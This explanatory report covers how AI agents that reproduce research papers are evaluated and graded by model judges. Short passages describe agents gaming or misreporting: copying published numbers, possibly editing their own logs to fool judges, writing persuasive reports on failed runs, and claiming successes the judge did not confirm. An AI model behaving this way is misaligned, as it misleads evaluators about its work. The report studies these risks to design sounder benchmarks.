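Errington and colleagues distinguish experiments that never reach their main measurement from failed replications. Such an experiment does not contradict the original claim, but it can still raise doubts. If the method does not work as described, the original team may not have obtained its result in the way it reported. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, replicators stopped work on four papers without any experimental outcome, although reviewers had approved all the protocols.

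### Different answers from the same data

A reanalysis rules out most of these explanations because everyone has the same data and nobody has to repeat an experiment. Any difference in results then comes mainly from the analyst's choice of method or from mistakes.

SCORE gave each of 100 claims to at least five analysts. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports on the 504 reanalyses by 457 people. Each analyst received the original paper and data, chose a suitable method and reached a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In a second task, the analyst produced one estimate to compare with a published number.

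To compare estimates, Aczel and colleagues converted them to Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. They counted an estimate as the same if it was within 0.05 of the original. By that rule, 34% of the reanalyses gave the same estimate, and 57% did when the tolerance was 0.20.

The analysts agreed more often on the conclusion. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or could not tell in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Every analyst agreed with the original authors on 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half of the analysts did on 80.

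All five reanalyses supported the original for 34% of the claims. If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of doing so, the figure would be about 22% (0.74⁵), which suggests that claims differ in how much they depend on the analysis. Every reanalysis supported the original for nearly half of the experimental claims but less than a third of the observational ones, perhaps because researchers who control the data collection leave fewer choices to the analyst.

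Poor statistical skills do not seem to explain the disagreements. Analysts who rated their own expertise higher were no more likely to match the original. Other researchers who reviewed the methods did not find that inadequate analyses caused the variation. The published numbers were not usually wrong either, because SCORE had already checked most of them by reproducing them from the same data and had removed the papers that failed.

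The analysts' estimates tended to be smaller than the originals, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the new analysts may have leaned towards smaller ones. The study may also understate how much analysts would differ, since they could all see the original method and some may have followed it.

Two competent people can therefore reach different conclusions about a claim without either making a mistake. They may choose different but equally defensible analyses of the same data, or run the same experiment and get different results by chance. A disagreement is evidence of an error only if it is larger than these sources of variation would produce. This also applies when one of the two is an AI agent.

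### Which safeguards helped

Replication teams tried to prevent avoidable failures by contacting the original authors, having experts review protocols in advance, using large samples and, in some cases, running each study in several laboratories. The evidence that these safeguards work is uneven.

Replicators need to contact the original authors when a paper leaves out necessary details. In one cancer study, the authors supplied the tumour cells, the exact strain of mice and the rule for when to end the experiment, none of which the team could have got from the paper. Contact is less clearly useful when replicators already have a workable protocol. Murphy and colleagues asked original authors for data, clarifications and comments on the plans, and still had the lowest success rate of the replication projects. For reproductions on the same data, the best evidence comes from an experiment by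 Breznau and colleagues, in which teams that received the original code matched more of the published results.

Advance review did not make effects noticeably larger in Many Labs 5. Its clearer benefit is making critics state their objections before they know the result. In one cancer study, the team could not get all the original cell lines, and the reviewers accepted substitutes without objection. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers pointed to the substitutes as a likely reason and asked the team to call the result inconclusive. The team reported the objection as a possibility for others to test but did not change its verdict. Without the earlier review, readers could not have known that the objection was new.

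Large samples are the best protection against chance, but many projects chose their sample size by assuming the published effect was accurate. A replication with 123 participants has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. If the true correlation is 0.10, that chance falls to about 20%, and the replicators would need roughly 780 participants to get back to 80%. These correlations are the median original and replication effects in SCORE, so the problem is common. Replicators should plan for an effect well below the published one.

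Using several laboratories costs the most, but it gives the most information about why a replication failed. If one laboratory in eight finds no effect, the cause is probably chance or something about that laboratory. If all eight find none, the problem is more likely to be the original finding or something in their shared protocol. Running two protocols in the same laboratories, as Ebersole and colleagues did, helps distinguish between these last two possibilities.

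## Was it the agent or the paper that failed?

Researchers traced the causes of failed replications by repeating a study in several laboratories, changing one thing at a time and questioning the original authors. In most AI tests, an agent gets one attempt at a paper and nobody consults the authors. If the attempt fails, evaluators have only the agent's log and a rough idea of how many such papers are reproducible. To judge whether the paper is to blame, they need to know how good the agent is, which the test was supposed to measure.

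### How much one failure reveals

The formula from the first section, score = b × p + (1 − b) × q, has three unknowns: the base rate b, the agent's success rate p on reproducible claims, and its success rate q on the rest. One score cannot determine all three. In this section, q includes both suspect matches and false successes that the judge accepts.

Now take a single failure. The paper is at fault if competent people could not have reproduced the claim either. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance of this:

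P(paper at fault | failure) = (1 − b)(1 − q) / [(1 − b)(1 − q) + b(1 − p)]

Suppose b is 0.64, close to Raff's rate for machine learning papers, and q is 0.02. Of 100 claims, 36 are irreproducible, and the agent fails on about 35 of them. If p is 0.5, the agent also fails on 32 of the 64 reproducible claims, so the paper is at fault in 35 of 67 failures, or 52%. If p is 0.9, the agent fails on only about 6 reproducible claims, so the paper is at fault in 85% of failures.

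A success is much stronger evidence than a failure, as long as agents rarely succeed on irreproducible claims. If an agent succeeds on 50% of reproducible claims and 2% of irreproducible ones, a success is 25 times as likely on a reproducible claim as on an irreproducible one. A failure is only about twice as likely on an irreproducible claim as on a reproducible one, so it would take nearly five independent failures to cancel out one success. If careless grading or loose standards raised the 2% to 20%, a success would be only 2.5 times as likely on a reproducible claim.

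### Why several failures can count as one

Evaluators could run several agents on the same paper and blame the paper if they all fail. If the agents' failures are independent, the evidence builds up quickly. In the last row below, the failures are correlated. The agents still reproduce half of the reproducible claims on average, but half of those claims are easy for every agent (a 90% chance of success) and the other half are hard for every agent (10%).

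| Agents' success on reproducible claims | Paper at fault after one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every claim | 52% | 68% | 81% |
| 90% on every claim | 85% | 98% | over 99% |
| 90% on easy claims, 10% on hard ones | 52% | 57% | 59% |

In the last row, the second and third failures add little, because a first failure already suggests that the claim is a hard one.

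Similar models are likely to have trouble with the same claims. They are trained on much of the same public text and code, so they may fill a gap in a paper with the same wrong guess. Tests make shared failures more likely by giving every agent the same conditions. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues gave all four agents the same scaffold, prompts, budgets, computers and judge.

Some problems that the agents shared came solely from the computers they ran on. Some software packages have no ready-made version for those computers' type of processor, which explains five of the eight installation failures that MiniMax-M2.7 had on papers with code, data and weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same problem. On one paper it rebuilt the missing package from source. On another it used a substitute that it had not checked, and the judge disqualified the run. An evaluator who saw two agents fail on that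 second paper might have suspected the authors, but the hardware was the more likely cause.

### How the RECLAIM runs failed

The logs can narrow down the cause. Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read the log of each run and label its main outcome:

| Main outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran the experiment faithfully, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
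| Rebuilt the method without checking it | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released artifact | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the authors' release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The judge confirmed 73 reproductions, one of which has the label for the wrong artifact. Excluding that one, 223 of the 327 failed runs (about two thirds) went wrong before the agent had properly tested the claim.

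The agents' most common mistake was to implement the method from the paper's description without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Of the 63 runs that failed this way, 38 were on papers without code. In the successful runs, agents that had to rebuild a component checked it against a published number before running the full experiment.

The agents also stopped early. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing allowance, and all the runs together used 1,888 of the 10,208 hours available. A researcher whose first result was wrong could have spent some of the remaining hours looking for the cause. Salunkhe and colleagues point to a similar pattern in MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild whole programs. In that test, 97.4% of attempts ended before the agent had used half of its text allowance.

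Some apparent agent errors originate in the released materials. For seven papers, the released model's description or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper. An agent that relies on the file runs the wrong experiment, although a careful researcher might notice the conflict. Such conflicts may help explain why the stronger agents measured the wrong artifact as often as the weaker ones, even though the stronger agents were less likely to leave a rebuilt method unchecked.

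The 76 faithful runs that missed the tolerance are the hardest to attribute to either the agent or the paper without human reproductions to compare them with. Of these, 37 were on papers without weights, 24 on papers with everything released and 15 on papers without code.

If the agent ran the experiment correctly but missed the published result, the chance that the paper is at fault depends on the tolerance. The same formula gives this chance if 1 − p is replaced by the share of correct runs that miss a reproducible result. If the tolerance is wide enough that only 5% of correct runs miss a reproducible result, the paper is at fault in 92% of misses. If it is so narrow that 64% do, as in the earlier example with a tolerance of one percentage point, the paper is at fault in 46% of misses.

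A run that never tested the claim is much weaker evidence against the paper. If such runs are equally common on good and bad papers, the chance that the paper is at fault stays at 36%, the same as before the run. In practice it should be a little higher, because some of these runs are stopped by the paper's missing files or broken code. A benchmark that records every failure as a zero doesn't distinguish these runs from ones that tested the claim and failed to reproduce it.

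### Thousands of attempts at ICML 2026 papers

Hugging Face's ICML challenge was the closest AI counterpart to the human projects that repeated one study in many laboratories. Anyone could attempt any paper, and repeat attempts were welcome. Abid reported in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days, covering 35,908 claims. The automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were reproduced in full. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent attempts gave conflicting results for 242 papers.

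The scoring rewarded participants for reaching a verdict. They earned two points for verifying or falsifying a claim, one for a small-scale "toy" test, and none for an inconclusive result. Because both verdicts earned the same, participants had no reason to favour the paper. But a hasty falsification also earned as much as a careful one if the judge accepted it.

Publishing many logbooks also earned many points. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, recalculated the scores from the public records. The leader had 3,863 points from 363 logbooks and ProCreations had 3,805 from 352, which is about 19 logbooks a day each. The 58-point gap came from how many of their claims ended as toy or inconclusive, not from whose verdicts were right. However, the organisers reviewed the logbooks before confirming any winner and offered a separate prize for the best falsification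 or negative result, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026).

Participants had little computing power. Hugging Face offered $20 of credit to each of the first 750 who asked. Salunkhe and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour, so at that rate the credit buys 10 hours for all of a participant's papers, compared with up to 96 hours for a single paper in RECLAIM.

Hugging Face also let agents substitute a similar open model if a paper's contribution did not depend on a particular language model. Agents had to document the change but did not have to label the test "toy". This was sensible for papers that used expensive closed models, but some falsifications may be due to the substitute model rather than a problem with the claim.

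At the extreme, a logbook could contain no test of the paper. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena took on PipeSD, a system for dividing a language model's work between the cloud and a local device. The experiment gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten mathematics problems and recorded that it solved seven. It did not involve PipeSD's method, so the result is not evidence for or against the paper, yet JIghomena expected four points for toy-scale tests. JIghomena used the same ten-problem format for a paper on processing long texts, where the model solved three, and that result is not evidence for or against that paper either.

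### Conflicting verdicts on one claim

The commenter on ProCreations' post found 405 claims that the judge marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. They came from 240 papers, close to Abid's count of 242. Of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, 142 were of claims that the judge marked as verified in another participant's logbook.

One of these conflicts concerned a corollary in *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, a paper that Tang also attempted. The corollary covers values of a parameter, α, up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the "balanced" point was a local maximum, which contradicts the corollary. Another participant, AceVikings, tested values from 0.1 to 0.5 at three widths and got results that agreed with the corollary. AceVikings also saw a mismatch at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence.

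The judge accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for its verdict. The commenter considered the test at the endpoint the better experiment, and logic supports that view, because one valid counterexample refutes a claim that includes the endpoint, and no number of successful tests inside the range can establish it. The rule that a success outweighs several failures applies to empirical results, where an agent can fail in many ways but will rarely get the right number by accident, but not to a mathematical claim of this kind.

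Averaging the verdicts would have hidden all this. A paper with one "verified" and one "falsified" verdict would be scored as half reproduced, although the corollary as stated is either true or false. A reviewer has to look at what each agent tested.

Some falsifications survived such a review. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, and counterexamples that appeared only in long runs. In another case, the loss function in the code differed from the one in the theory. In a fourth, padding tokens (filler that makes texts equally long) had distorted an evaluation. Some authors whom the organisers contacted confirmed the problems and began corrections.

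Other falsifications were rejected because reviewers found that the agent had made the mistake. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. The share confirmed by such a check directly measures how far to trust an agent when it blames a paper. Abid concluded that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions, interpret behaviour over long runs and assess non-numerical results.

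### The SAI review of the top papers

SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined papers from the same conference and got results that look even worse for the authors. Its agents reviewed all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for oral presentation, out of 23,918 submissions. They downloaded the code, data and models, ran experiments and compared the output with the paper. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI completed reproductions of 105 papers, reproducing more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in 8.

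程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same 34 and 8 but counts them out of 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The share above 80% is therefore either 8% or 9%. A bigger problem is that the two articles define failure differently. 程 reports that 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced, which counts a paper as a failure if 40% or less of its claims were reproduced, even if two of its five claims held up. 机器之心 treats 80% as the pass mark, so more than nine in ten fail. 程 adds that failing to reproduce a paper is very different from finding fraud.

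The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. The median rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI left out experiments that its agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. A good part of the shortfall therefore came from claims that the agents had not fully tested, and neither median is an estimate of how many papers are unsound.

Cost explains why. SAI estimated that the median cost of rerunning one of these papers in full would be about $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices. The estimate was above $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. RECLAIM's attempts cost about $12 each, because each covered only one inexpensive experiment.

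SAI's strongest evidence against particular papers does not depend on how skilled its agents were. One paper advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% had been trained in the released model, about eight times as many. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its code included neither that model nor a script to calculate the scores. Anyone can check these discrepancies by opening the files, though they could have an innocent explanation, such as the wrong version being uploaded.

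Four papers relied on models that are no longer available. Nobody can repeat those experiments as published, so the papers' claims should be classed as irreproducible, even though the authors may have reported their results accurately.

SAI and the Hugging Face participants worked on papers from the same conference, so someone could compare their results on the 168 oral papers claim by claim. The two efforts used different software and graders. If a claim failed in both for the same documented reason, that would be much stronger evidence of a problem with the paper than two failures under the same system.

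### Papers with known answers

Calibration papers deal with the problem most directly, because they measure p and q separately. The agent's success rate on papers that people have reproduced is an estimate of p, and its success rate on papers where careful human attempts failed is an estimate of q. With both, evaluators can work backwards from the score on the remaining papers to the base rate:

b = (score − q) / (p − q)

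Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the score is 32.7%, p is 0.5 and q is 0.02, then b is 0.64.

Estimating p and q precisely takes many papers. If the agent reproduces 10 of 20 good calibration papers, p could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the formula then allows any base rate from 45% to 100%. With 50 successes on 100 papers, p is between about 40% and 60%, and the base rate is between 53% and 81%. That range would be wider if it also allowed for chance in the score itself. Evaluators would need even more bad papers, about 150 without a single recorded success, to be 95% confident that q is below 2%.

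Evaluators who only want to compare agents need p but not the base rate. Even 20 or 30 good calibration papers would be useful for this, provided they resemble the rest of the test in field, computing needs and released artifacts. If the calibration papers are easier, p will be too high, and evaluators will blame too many of the other failures on the papers.

Human reproduction projects can supply some of the papers. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that checked 64 articles published in that journal in 2024 and 2025. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% when they started from the authors' final dataset and 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The rate of complete failure was 9.0% from the final dataset and 37.3% from the raw data.

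Whether an article is good for calibration therefore depends on the task. If people reproduced an article from its final dataset and an agent given that dataset fails, the agent probably made a mistake. If the agent gets only the raw data, the human success is little evidence of an agent mistake, because the article may not explain how the data were cleaned. Most of these articles were also attempted by only one team, so a second team should confirm the failures before a benchmark treats them as known bad cases.

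Machine learning has less to draw on. The *Vibe Coding Reproducibility Challenge* invited people to reproduce three papers with the help of language models. The organisers chose the papers partly based on what they knew about their history and existing implementations. Three papers are too few to calibrate a benchmark, but that kind of background knowledge makes a paper useful for calibration.

Evaluators can easily create test cases with known flaws by damaging papers that can be reproduced. They could change a learning rate in the text, delete a script that prepares the data, or raise the published accuracy by five points. If they raise the accuracy, an agent that honestly runs the experiment should get a different result, while one that copies from the paper will report the altered number. Evaluators should also give the intact version to a separate run of the same agent. If that run succeeds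 and the run on the damaged version fails, the planted error probably caused the failure.

Planted errors have two weaknesses. An agent may remember the original paper and spot the change without running anything, and errors that evaluators invent may be easier to find than the ones authors make. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses problems that people have reported on GitHub, where many authors publish their code, to test whether agents can identify what blocks a reproduction. It covers 1,149 recent machine learning papers. The reported problems are ones that people actually encountered, although some may be minor, and a paper without reports may simply have had few users.

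### Investigating the failures that remain

For papers without a known answer, evaluators can have people attempt a random sample of the ones the agent failed to reproduce. Suppose they choose 25 of RECLAIM's 76 faithful misses, and people get the published result in 15. That would suggest that about 60% of the 76 could be reproduced, with a plausible range of 41% to 77%. If each attempt took ten hours, like a task in PaperBenchX, the check would take 250 hours. The people need the same machines and artifacts as the agent. The sample should also include some of the agent's successes, since otherwise the check would never uncover a false success.

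An easier first step is to rerun the agent's code with different random seeds. If the published number falls within the range of the repeated runs, chance alone can explain the miss. If the runs all give similar results that don't match the published number, either the agent's version of the experiment or the paper is wrong, and someone has to compare the two.

Using several agents helps most when they combine models from different developers with different scaffolds and hardware, because they are then less likely to share a weakness. They are mainly useful for ruling out a fault in the paper, since one clean success shows that the result can be obtained. If all of them fail, evaluators have a reason to investigate but still don't know whether the paper or the agents are at fault.

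Authors can sometimes settle the matter quickly. They usually have reason not to admit an error, so an admission is strong evidence, and the corrections after the ICML challenge are the best confirmation that its agents found real faults. A denial is weaker evidence, and silence is hardly any. If authors supply a missing setting that makes the experiment work, the finding may be sound and the description incomplete, and evaluators should record the two separately. Salunkhe and colleagues decided against a full human check of RECLAIM partly because it would be difficult to confirm the intended procedure with each paper's authors.

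Finally, a test can require the agent to explain each failure and cite evidence. Agents seem able to do this when the fault is in the code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code, then used a second pass to try to refute its findings. For the 87 papers with retrievable code, 609 discrepancies remained, a median of 7 per paper. Eleven machine learning researchers then evaluated 120 of these discrepancies and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial.

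That error rate is low enough for people to use such findings as a starting point, especially since each cites a specific place in the code and the paper. But it measures only how often a reported discrepancy is real, not how many the agent missed or whether a discrepancy would change the paper's result. The median is seven discrepancies per paper, so an agent that fails through its own fault will nearly always find something in the paper to blame.

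The agent should therefore have to test its explanation for a failed replication. If it blames a setting that differs between the paper and the code, it can run the experiment both ways. If one version gives the published number, the difference explains the failure, and a reviewer can check this by running the same two commands. If neither does, the cause is still unknown, and the benchmark should have a category for that.

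## How much does the score depend on the judge?

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission by hand, so Starace and colleagues had a language model do it. RECLAIM, PaperBenchX and the ICML challenge also use models as judges. The judge's mistakes become part of every agent's score. In one comparison of two judges using the same rubric, one passed twice as many agent-written papers as the other.

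### How a model grades an attempt

PaperBench's judge grades each of the 8,316 criteria at the tips of the rubric trees separately. For each one, it receives the paper, that paper's whole rubric, the criterion and part of the submission. A full submission is often too long for the model to read, so the judge first ranks the files by relevance and keeps the top ten. It then gives a 1 if the submission meets the criterion and a 0 if not. Ordinary code combines these scores into the weighted average.

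Starace and colleagues kept splitting criteria until they estimated that an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge sees different files for different types of criterion. It reads the source code but not the results when deciding whether the code looks correct. It reads the results and the log of the clean rerun, but not the source code, when deciding whether a result matches the paper. Because the judge can't see how the code produced a result, code that simply prints the published accuracy could pass the result criterion and lose credit only on the criteria about the code.

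RECLAIM's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, grades a whole attempt at once. Salunkhe and colleagues give it the target, a list of the run's files and the rubric, and let it investigate for up to 25 rounds. It traces the reported numbers, recomputes any that the logs leave in doubt, and checks that the agent ran the right experiment on the right data at the right scale. It then gives the highest mark from 0 to 10 that the evidence supports.

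The judge also lists any violations it finds and rates how serious they are. A fixed program then sets the final mark. One serious violation, such as a number copied from the paper, sets the mark to zero whatever the judge proposed. A mark of 6 or more drops to 1 if the judge recorded that it found no evidence of the code running. 55 runs got zero for integrity violations.

A judge's score may be wrong if the agent has altered the evidence. RECLAIM's agents could write to the folder that held their own logs, and Salunkhe and colleagues had no check that would detect an edit. They told the judge to treat the files as unverified, but a carefully altered log could still mislead both the judge and the human graders who checked it, because they read the same files. Organisers can prevent this by storing a copy of the log where the agent cannot reach it.

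### How often judges agree with people

Both teams report the judge's agreement with people as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed. Recall is the share of people's passes that the judge also passed.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that agrees with people on every pass scores 1.

To test PaperBench's judge, Starace and colleagues built a separate benchmark called JudgeEval. They took partial reproductions of five papers, made from scratch or by modifying the authors' code, and graded every criterion by hand. Then they compared several models with the human grades:

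| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | none |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

They chose o3-mini because o1 cost more than twelve times as much for a gain of 0.01. Today's models are much stronger, but judging long agent outputs remains difficult. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested whether models can judge if such an output meets one written requirement, and found significant noise in the judgments of even advanced models.

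For RECLAIM, three people graded all 396 runs that started, without seeing the judge's marks. The judge's F1 on whether a run reproduced the result was 0.82. PaperBench's judge scored a similar 0.83, but on single criteria, where guessing scores 0.49. RECLAIM's F1 is for whole attempts, few of which succeed, so a judge that passed a random 18% of them would score only about 0.18.

An F1 score also doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. RECLAIM's judge passed 73 runs. If people passed only 51 runs, all of them among those 73, then 22 of the judge's passes were false. If people passed 105 runs, including all 73, then the judge missed 32 successes. The F1 score is 0.82 in both cases, but people would put the agents' success rate at 13% in the first and 27% in the second. Organisers should therefore publish precision and recall separately, or the four counts behind them.

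Only one person graded each RECLAIM run, so nobody knows how often two graders would have disagreed. If the human graders made random mistakes on 7% of the runs, even a perfect judge would get an F1 of only about 0.83. The judge's 0.82 could therefore reflect its own errors, the graders' errors or both.

Human graders do make such errors. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had annotators decide whether numbers in agent-written papers came from the experiments the papers described. Two annotators gave the same label to 45 of 48 numbers. But when one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels, only 15 labels stayed the same.

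Having several people grade the same work shows how much disagreement is normal. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, compared a model judge with a pool of reviewers who did not know who had written each answer. The judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of theirs, but its marks for whether the result was correct had a correlation with human marks of 0.76 for answers written by people and 0.62 for answers written by models. Reproduction tests grade the work of models, so organisers should check their judge on agents' actual submissions, which JudgeEval's purpose-built reproductions may not resemble.

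### What the errors do to a score

Suppose RECLAIM's judge has a precision and recall of 0.82. Then about 60 of its 73 passes are correct and 13 are false, and it misses another 13 successes. It correctly rejects the remaining 310 runs, which are 96% of the 323 real failures, and wrongly passes the other 4%.

A 4% error rate sounds small, but it matters a lot for a weak agent, because most of its attempts are failures that the judge might wrongly pass. Let t be the agent's true success rate, r the judge's recall and f the share of failures it passes. Then

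score = t × r + (1 − t) × f

If a judge passes 82% of real successes and 4% of failures, an agent that truly succeeds 5% of the time scores 0.05 × 0.82 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.079, or about 8%. Nearly half of its passes are false successes. For a strong agent, missed successes matter more. An agent with a true success rate of 60% scores 51%, and a perfect one scores 82%.

If the error rates are known, evaluators can work backwards:

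t = (score − f) / (r − f)

This is the same correction that recovers the base rate of reproducible papers from an agent's score. It raises DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 27% to 29% and lowers MiniMax-M2.7 from 10% to 8%, so the gap between the best and worst agents widens slightly.

The corrected figures are uncertain too. With 13 false passes among 323 failures, f could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%, which puts MiniMax-M2.7's true rate between 4% and 10%. The correction also assumes the judge makes the same kinds of error with every agent. An agent that writes persuasive reports about failed runs might get more false passes than the others.

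PaperBench's results show that a judge's error rate changes with the submissions it grades, so a rate measured on one group may be wrong for another. PaperBench's judge was wrong about 17% of the time on JudgeEval. If it wrongly passed 17% of unmet criteria in every submission, no agent's average score could be much below 17%. But GPT-4o averaged 4.1% and o3-mini 2.6%. The judge must have wrongly passed a much smaller share of unmet criteria in those weak submissions, probably because an entirely missing experiment is easy to spot.

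The success rate also depends on the pass mark. Of RECLAIM's 73 successes, 52 scored 8 out of 10, the lowest passing mark. Under the rubric, a run gets an 8 if it met the target with minor caveats, such as a departure from the paper's procedure that did not change the measured quantity. Deciding whether a departure meets that condition takes judgement. A judge one point stricter on those 52 runs would have cut the overall success rate from 18% to 5%.

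### What happens when the judge changes

Using the agents' own verdicts is the cheapest alternative to a judge, but it would have changed RECLAIM's ranking. By these verdicts, MiniMax-M2.7, which RECLAIM ranked weakest of the four agents, was more than twice as successful as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which it ranked strongest.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had at least 8 confirmed successes that it never claimed. The judge can therefore have confirmed at most 65 of the 128 successes that the four agents claimed, which leaves about half or more of the claims unconfirmed. Applying the same discount to every agent would not correct the claimed counts, because it would make DeepSeek-V4-Flash's count even less accurate.

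Replacing one model judge with another can also change the score a lot. Salunkhe and colleagues cite AI-Researcher, a system that writes complete research papers. The share of its papers judged comparable to the human originals ranged from 13.64% to 81.82% depending on the model judge, which is consistent with 3 and 18 papers out of 22. They also cite Agent Laboratory, whose papers averaged 6.1 out of 10 from model reviewers and 3.8 from people. In a third study, an automated review accepted 10 of 45 agent-written manuscripts. Of the human reviews of those 10, 59% identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

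These judges were rating finished papers, where quality is partly a matter of taste and a missing experiment can be hard to notice in a polished text. Judges should disagree less when they have logs and a fixed target. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a case closer to this by having a second judge repeat the official judge's check of research integrity on 30 submissions from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers to published research. Both judges used the same instructions, rubric and grading code, and could inspect the agents' files.

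The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed 6 of the 30 submissions, and the second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12. The second judge passed 7 that the official judge had failed and failed 1 that it had passed. The judges ran in different software with different access to files, so the difference in results may not come entirely from the models. Both judges ranked the agents' developers in the same order, so the ranking was more stable than the pass rate, but 30 submissions are too few to show that the ranking would hold for the whole benchmark.

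The pass rule magnified a modest disagreement between the judges. The second judge's failure rate on integrity criteria was on average only 5.4 percentage points lower per submission, but a submission had to meet every criterion to pass, and the benchmark has about 18 integrity criteria per submission. If failures were independent, a judge that failed 10% of criteria would pass 15% of submissions (0.9¹⁸), and a judge that failed 5% would pass 40% (0.95¹⁸). A score with partial credit would hardly change. Any test that counts only complete reproductions is similarly sensitive to small differences between judges.

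### Grading the same attempt again

Models can give different answers to the same question, so some organisers have the judge grade each attempt several times. This corrects only the part of the error that varies between repeats. If B is the variance of the judge's consistent error and W the variance between repeats, the average of k grades has an error variance of

B + W/k

More repeats shrink the second term but never the first.

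In the available tests, a judge model's decisions vary little when it repeats them, but different judge models disagree noticeably more. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had the same judge repeat 510 decisions about rubric criteria, and it gave the same answer every time on 99.2% of them. Agreement between different judge models, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, compared with 0.98 for repeats by one model. Kappa is 0 if two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

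Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a wider gap. When each of their two judges graded the same work again, its grades matched on at least 93% of criteria, but the two judges' grades matched each other on 82%, with a kappa of 0.51. For a fixed budget, a second judge therefore gives more information than a second grade from the same judge. When the two disagree, a person can check the evidence, as reviewers had to do for the conflicting verdicts in the ICML challenge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not settle their judges' disagreements this way, so nobody knows which judge was closer to an expert's view.

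### Rubrics written by a model

Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on each PaperBench rubric. Not every team can spend that long. According to *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*, the ReplicationBench team, whose test uses astrophysics papers, found the annotation and judging costs of rubrics hard to justify.

Hughes and colleagues automated the work for Replica, in which agents try to reproduce a single figure from a paper. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each figure from short, general instructions. It is not shown the original figure, to keep the rubric focused on the paper's claim rather than details such as axis ranges. The rubric covers how closely the new figure matches the original, how well it supports the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted honestly.

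The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It has ten minutes to examine the agent's files, the log and the original figure, and it can rerun the code. It gives each of the five items a mark from 0 to 1 and averages them. An agent with 0.9 on the first four items and 0 for honesty would still average 0.72. A judge that noticed cheating would probably lower the other marks too, but the scoring rules do not require this. RECLAIM's rule that a copied number means a score of zero is safer.

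To check the judge, Hughes and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 researchers who had a PhD or were completing one. Each ranking ordered three or six attempts at the same figure. Rankings are a good way to check whether a judge can tell better work from worse, which Replica needs because it uses the marks to train an agent. They do not show whether a mark of 0.7 is good enough to count as a reproduction.

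A rubric written by a model also reflects that model's preferences. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that rubrics written by one model are consistent with each other but differ widely from those written by other models. Switching the model that writes the rubrics may therefore change the test.

Even the wording of the criteria can matter. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a simple predictor on the text of rubric criteria. The predictor did better than chance at predicting a model judge's verdicts without seeing the graded work. Some of this is expected, because attempts fail difficult criteria more often whoever grades them. The study did not establish that wording affects the verdicts, but organisers can test this by rewording some criteria and regrading the same attempts.

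Clearer wording is not a complete solution. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified rubrics without using any human grades, and the model judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. High agreement between judges can mean they share a misreading, so it can't replace a comparison with human grades.

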